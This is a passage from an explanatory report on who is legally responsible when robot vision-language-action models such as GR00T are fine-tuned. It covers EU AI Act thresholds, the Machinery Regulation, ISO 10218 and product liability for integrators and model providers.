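Such firms are also hard to find. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so spending figures are a poor guide to how widely American companies use these models. The House Homeland Security Committee says a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The same could happen with an open VLA in a packing robot, and the warehouse that bought the robot might not know whose model it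 was running.

The two chairs' remedy includes more open release. They want the United States to build its own downloadable models because they found no American alternative with the same mix of price, performance and flexibility. Robotics is different because two American companies, NVIDIA and Runway, publish weights, so an integrator refused by DeepMind wouldn't have to turn to a Chinese model.

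Competing models that are open now may not stay open. The committee reports that some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Physical Intelligence has also restricted access by offering its latest models only through an API. Firms can usually keep running the versions they already have, but those versions gradually become outdated.

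Firms that have left are slow to return. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. An integrator replacing the VLA in a packing robot would also have to record new demonstrations if the old ones didn't suit the new model, and repeat its safety tests before anyone worked beside the robot again.

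## Who is legally responsible after fine-tuning in the European Union

A company that sells a packing robot in the European Union has to make the robot safe, even if the model provider disclaims responsibility in its license. The AI Act regulates AI models and the systems built on them. The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines, and the Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. Most of the duties under these laws fall on the integrator.

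| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Since August 2, 2025; models released earlier have until August 2, 2027 |
| Fines for breaching those duties | Since August 2, 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | From January 20, 2027 |
| Further AI requirements for machinery | By August 2, 2028 |

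The last date comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. The regulation delayed the rules for high-risk AI in products by a year and moved most of those that apply to machinery into machinery law.

### Whether a VLA is a general-purpose AI model

Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission bases its enforcement of these duties on its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under these guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

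A VLA that outputs only motor commands doesn't meet this test, regardless of how long it was trained. For example, the Commission excludes from the category a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to play chess or video games. Like the VLA, that model chooses actions and doesn't produce text.

An exception covers a model that fails the test but still shows "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers of robot foundation models advertise this range, but most VLAs need fine-tuning before they are competent on a new robot. The exception would fit GR00T 2 better, since it completed 40% of attempts at new tasks without any demonstrations.

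GR00T 2 might also pass the ordinary test. It is a world action model, so it predicts camera images as well as actions. If it generates those images from a written instruction and its training took enough computation, the Commission could treat it as a text-to-video model. The vision-language model inside GR00T N1.7 could count as general-purpose by itself, even if the complete VLA doesn't.

Classification would bring the provider more paperwork, but no duty to test a robot near people. The heavier duties to assess and reduce risks apply only to models with "systemic risk," which is presumed under the AI Act when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. An integrator would still benefit from a description of what the model can and can't do.

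Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the formal documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The European Commission is more tolerant of safety terms than the Open Source Definition is. A license can restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular users. A short clause that bans arming robots would probably qualify. NVIDIA's guardrail clause is more doubtful because it limits how people may modify the model, and the Commission expects an open license to let people modify it freely.

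### How much fine-tuning makes a firm responsible for the model

A firm that modifies a general-purpose model can take on the AI Act's duties for its modification. According to the Commission, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the firm can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

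NVIDIA's sample fine-tuning job for N1.7 shows how far an ordinary integrator is from this threshold, supposing that the rule covered VLAs at all. The job runs for 2,000 steps with 32 samples each, or 64,000 samples. NVIDIA doesn't give the number of tokens per sample (the pieces into which a model divides its input), so the calculation assumes 500:

64,000 × 500 = 3.2 × 10⁷ tokens

The Commission's approximation for large language models is 6 × parameters × tokens. With three billion parameters, this gives

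6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The threshold, a third of 10²³ operations, is about 3.3 × 10²², or 58,000 times the compute estimated for the fine-tuning job. The formula is only a rough guide for a VLA, but even with ten times as many tokens per sample, the threshold would be 5,800 times the job's compute. One high-end NVIDIA processor would take more than two years to reach the threshold at the speed and utilization the Commission assumes.

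The gap is smaller when the fine-tuning job is compared with the original model's training. NVIDIA trained N1.7 on 20,854 hours of video filmed by people wearing cameras. At one sample per second, with each sample used once, that makes about 75 million samples, which is probably far too low an estimate. A third of that is still 390 times the size of the fine-tuning job. The number of tokens per sample doesn't affect this ratio if it is the same in both cases.

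According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and fine-tuning a robot model on a hundred demonstrations clearly isn't one. The amount of computation is also a poor measure of physical danger. A short training job could make an arm stop slowing down near a person's hand, while a much longer one might only improve its grip. The rule therefore does little to assign responsibility for a robot's safety.

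Gated fine-tuning can also make it unclear who made the modification. The European Commission decides this case by case, and considers that control over the weights may matter when fine-tuning runs through an API. Google DeepMind trains its testers' models on its own computers, so it has a weaker case than NVIDIA for saying that the customer made the change.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

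*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* states that manufacturers will have no period in which they can choose between the two laws. A packing robot that first goes on sale on January 19 must therefore meet the old rules, even though the new ones take effect the next day.

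An integrator that combines an arm, a gripper and a tuned VLA into a packing robot and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer. It is also the manufacturer if it builds the robot for its own warehouse. It must assess the risks of the intended use and of misuse it can reasonably foresee, reduce them, document the design and attach the CE mark, by which it declares that the machine complies with EU law. A provider's license can't transfer or remove these duties.

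Several of the requirements bear directly on the safety checks discussed above:

- The robot must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and it must record evidence of changes to its software.
- The manufacturer must make it possible to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.
- A lost network connection must not create a hazard, and the robot must not drop what it is holding.
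- A robot with "self-evolving" behavior that operates with some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space.

Under the rule on lost connections, a robot has to remain safe without a remote planner such as Gemini Robotics ER 2, so an integrator can't rely on Google's servers to keep an arm away from people. The software version log would show that a safety filter had been deleted, which NVIDIA has no way to detect under its license. However, the log is for national authorities checking compliance, and NVIDIA has no right to see it.

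The VLA's provider mostly escapes these duties. The Machinery Regulation covers software supplied on its own if it is a safety component, which means it serves a safety function and the machine can work without it. A VLA for packing boxes meets neither condition, because it isn't meant to protect anyone and the robot can't pack without it. If the provider also sold a separate filter that blocked movements toward people, it would become the manufacturer of a safety component. Unfortunately, this gives providers an incentive not to offer safety software.

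### The integrator's work under ISO 10218:2025

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, gives integrators more practical instructions. Its second part, revised in 2025, covers the complete robot application, including the gripper, the objects it handles and the layout of the workspace. The integrator has to assess the risks of that application, choose safeguards, check that they work as installed and give the user instructions for safe operation. The 2025 edition also includes guidance, previously in a separate document, on limiting contact force and pressure for robots that share space with people.

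A robot arm can meet the standard for robots and still be unsafe once an integrator fits it with a knife. A new VLA checkpoint can change the arm's path and speed even if the hardware stays the same, so the integrator should revisit the risk assessment after each round of fine-tuning.

ISO 10218 is voluntary, so an integrator can show compliance in other ways. Under the Machinery Regulation, authorities presume that a machine meets the legal requirements if it follows a European standard that covers them and is listed in the EU's Official Journal. An integrator should check that ISO 10218 is listed there before relying on it as proof.

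### When retraining makes the owner a manufacturer

A warehouse that buys a finished robot may later retrain its VLA for another job. If the retraining counts as a "substantial modification," the warehouse takes over the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine.

The European Union's conditions require that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change, and that the change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require further protection, either guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. A purely digital change can meet these conditions.

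| Retraining after the sale | Likely result |
|---|---|
| New box sizes, within limits that the manufacturer planned for | Not substantial |
| An unplanned task with a knife, which requires a laser scanner connected to the safety controls | Substantial |
| The arm moves closer to workers, but the existing scanner still stops it in time | Not substantial, because the robot needs no further protection |
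| The arm moves closer to workers and needs a new scanner, but the owner doesn't notice | Substantial if the manufacturer hadn't planned for it |

The final row follows from the wording because the test is whether the change requires more protection, regardless of whether the owner installs that protection. A warehouse could therefore become the legal manufacturer of an untested robot without anyone there realizing it. Consumers who modify a robot for their own use don't take on a manufacturer's duties.

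Responsibility depends largely on what the original manufacturer planned for. A manufacturer that advertises a robot customers can retrain for any task will struggle to argue later that it didn't foresee a particular one, and its risk assessment should have covered that task. A sensible manufacturer would specify the tools, speeds and workspaces for which retraining is allowed, then enforce those limits in the low-level controller.

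### When a learned safety function needs outside assessment

Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves. The Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, for safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behavior is at least partly "self-evolving." When a manufacturer builds such a system into a machine, a notified body must assess the system but not the rest of the machine.

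A tuned VLA that packs boxes while a conventional scanner protects people doesn't meet this description, because the VLA has no safety function. It would have one if the integrator removed the scanner and relied on the VLA to stop near people. The integrator might then need a notified body, and by the 3/*n* rule would find it very hard to prove by trial runs that the VLA stopped reliably enough.

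The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving." An integrator could argue that a tuned checkpoint with fixed weights no longer evolves, so it doesn't need outside assessment. An authority could reply that the behavior comes from machine learning and changes with each retraining. The first reading fits the ordinary meaning better, but it would exempt a person detector with fixed weights even if nobody could fully explain how it works. Until courts or authorities settle this, an integrator that wants to avoid the dispute can keep its safety functions in conventional equipment.

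The further requirements due by August 2028 will apply to high-risk AI in machinery and must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. An AI system is high-risk here if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and the product needs third-party assessment. The European Union has clarified that a system meant only for automation or convenience doesn't have a safety function. A packing VLA will therefore probably stay outside the high-risk rules as long as other equipment protects people.

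The list of AI Act articles that the Commission must carry over omits Article 25. Under that article, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing on what information and technical access it will give the system's maker. An integrator may therefore have to negotiate for the provider's safety test results without a law that supports its request.

### Who pays when a robot injures someone

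*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over a network. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states have to write the rules into their own law, so details may differ between countries.

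As IBF Solutions' *The new EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* explains, liability doesn't depend on fault. An injured worker has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes that it was defective. An integrator that ignored the Machinery Regulation would therefore start the case at a disadvantage.

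The worker can claim against the integrator as manufacturer of the robot. If the VLA was defective and made the robot defective, the worker can also claim against the VLA's provider as manufacturer of a component. If both are liable, the worker can recover the full amount from either.

After fine-tuning, the model's provider can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model, or that the defect came from the design of the finished robot. If GR00T N1.7 slowed a robot down near hands when NVIDIA released it, but stopped doing so after an integrator's training run, NVIDIA could run the original weights in the same situation to show the difference. An integrator that substantially modified the model outside NVIDIA's control would count as the manufacturer of the modified version.

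The defense that a defect appeared after release is weaker for a provider that keeps control. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it makes or authorizes a modification, or if it can supply software updates. It then can't use this defense if the defect was caused by its own software, a substantial modification under its control or a missing safety update. DeepMind would have trouble blaming a tester for a fault that arose in a training job on DeepMind's computers. A worker might argue that NVIDIA authorized an integrator's fine-tuning by allowing modification in its license, though a general permission seems a weak form of control.

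### Open-source releases, disclaimers and indemnities

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a tuned SmolVLA checkpoint for others to try should therefore be safe from claims, but an integrator that builds the checkpoint into a robot for sale is liable for defects in the checkpoint.

Releasing weights for free does not guarantee NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence the same exemption. Under EU product law, supply can be commercial even without payment, and NVIDIA gives GR00T away to potential buyers of its chips. Licenses that restrict use, such as the Gemma terms on π0, may also not qualify, because users must be able to use free and open-source software freely. No EU court appears to have decided how the exemption applies to a robot model.

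NVIDIA supplies its weights without a warranty, but this doesn't limit a worker's claim, because the directive prohibits contract terms that exclude or reduce liability toward the injured person. "As is" terms can still affect claims between companies, such as an integrator's claim for lost production.

An indemnity also applies only between the companies. Suppose a court orders NVIDIA to pay a worker €300,000, and the license requires the integrator to reimburse NVIDIA in full. If the integrator has only €50,000 left, NVIDIA must cover the other €250,000, and the worker still receives the full sum.

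In the United States, injured people rely mainly on state product liability law, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product. The country has no general federal equivalent of the CE mark for industrial robots, so responsibility depends more on contracts and lawsuits than in the European Union.

### Whether EU law rewards providers for keeping control

Under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, a company that supplies only a VLA has little reason to restrict access or host a check on its own servers. If it hands over the weights, most of the safety work falls to the integrator, but it can become liable for more of what happens later if it runs the training job or sends updates.

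The Product Liability Directive still gives a wealthy provider a reason to care about its customers' safety. An injured worker may prefer to sue NVIDIA rather than a five-person integrator, and the license can't prevent that. NVIDIA could protect itself by testing robots that run the original weights near people, keeping the results and publishing the model's known limits. It could also require commercial users to carry liability insurance, so that someone could pay the indemnity.

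Gating makes financial sense if the checks prevent enough injuries to outweigh the extra liability. DeepMind already handles its testers' recordings and tuned checkpoints, so a court might well ask why it missed an obvious fault in them. A provider that runs the training job but doesn't inspect the result is in the worst position because it takes on responsibility for the tuned model without making it safer.
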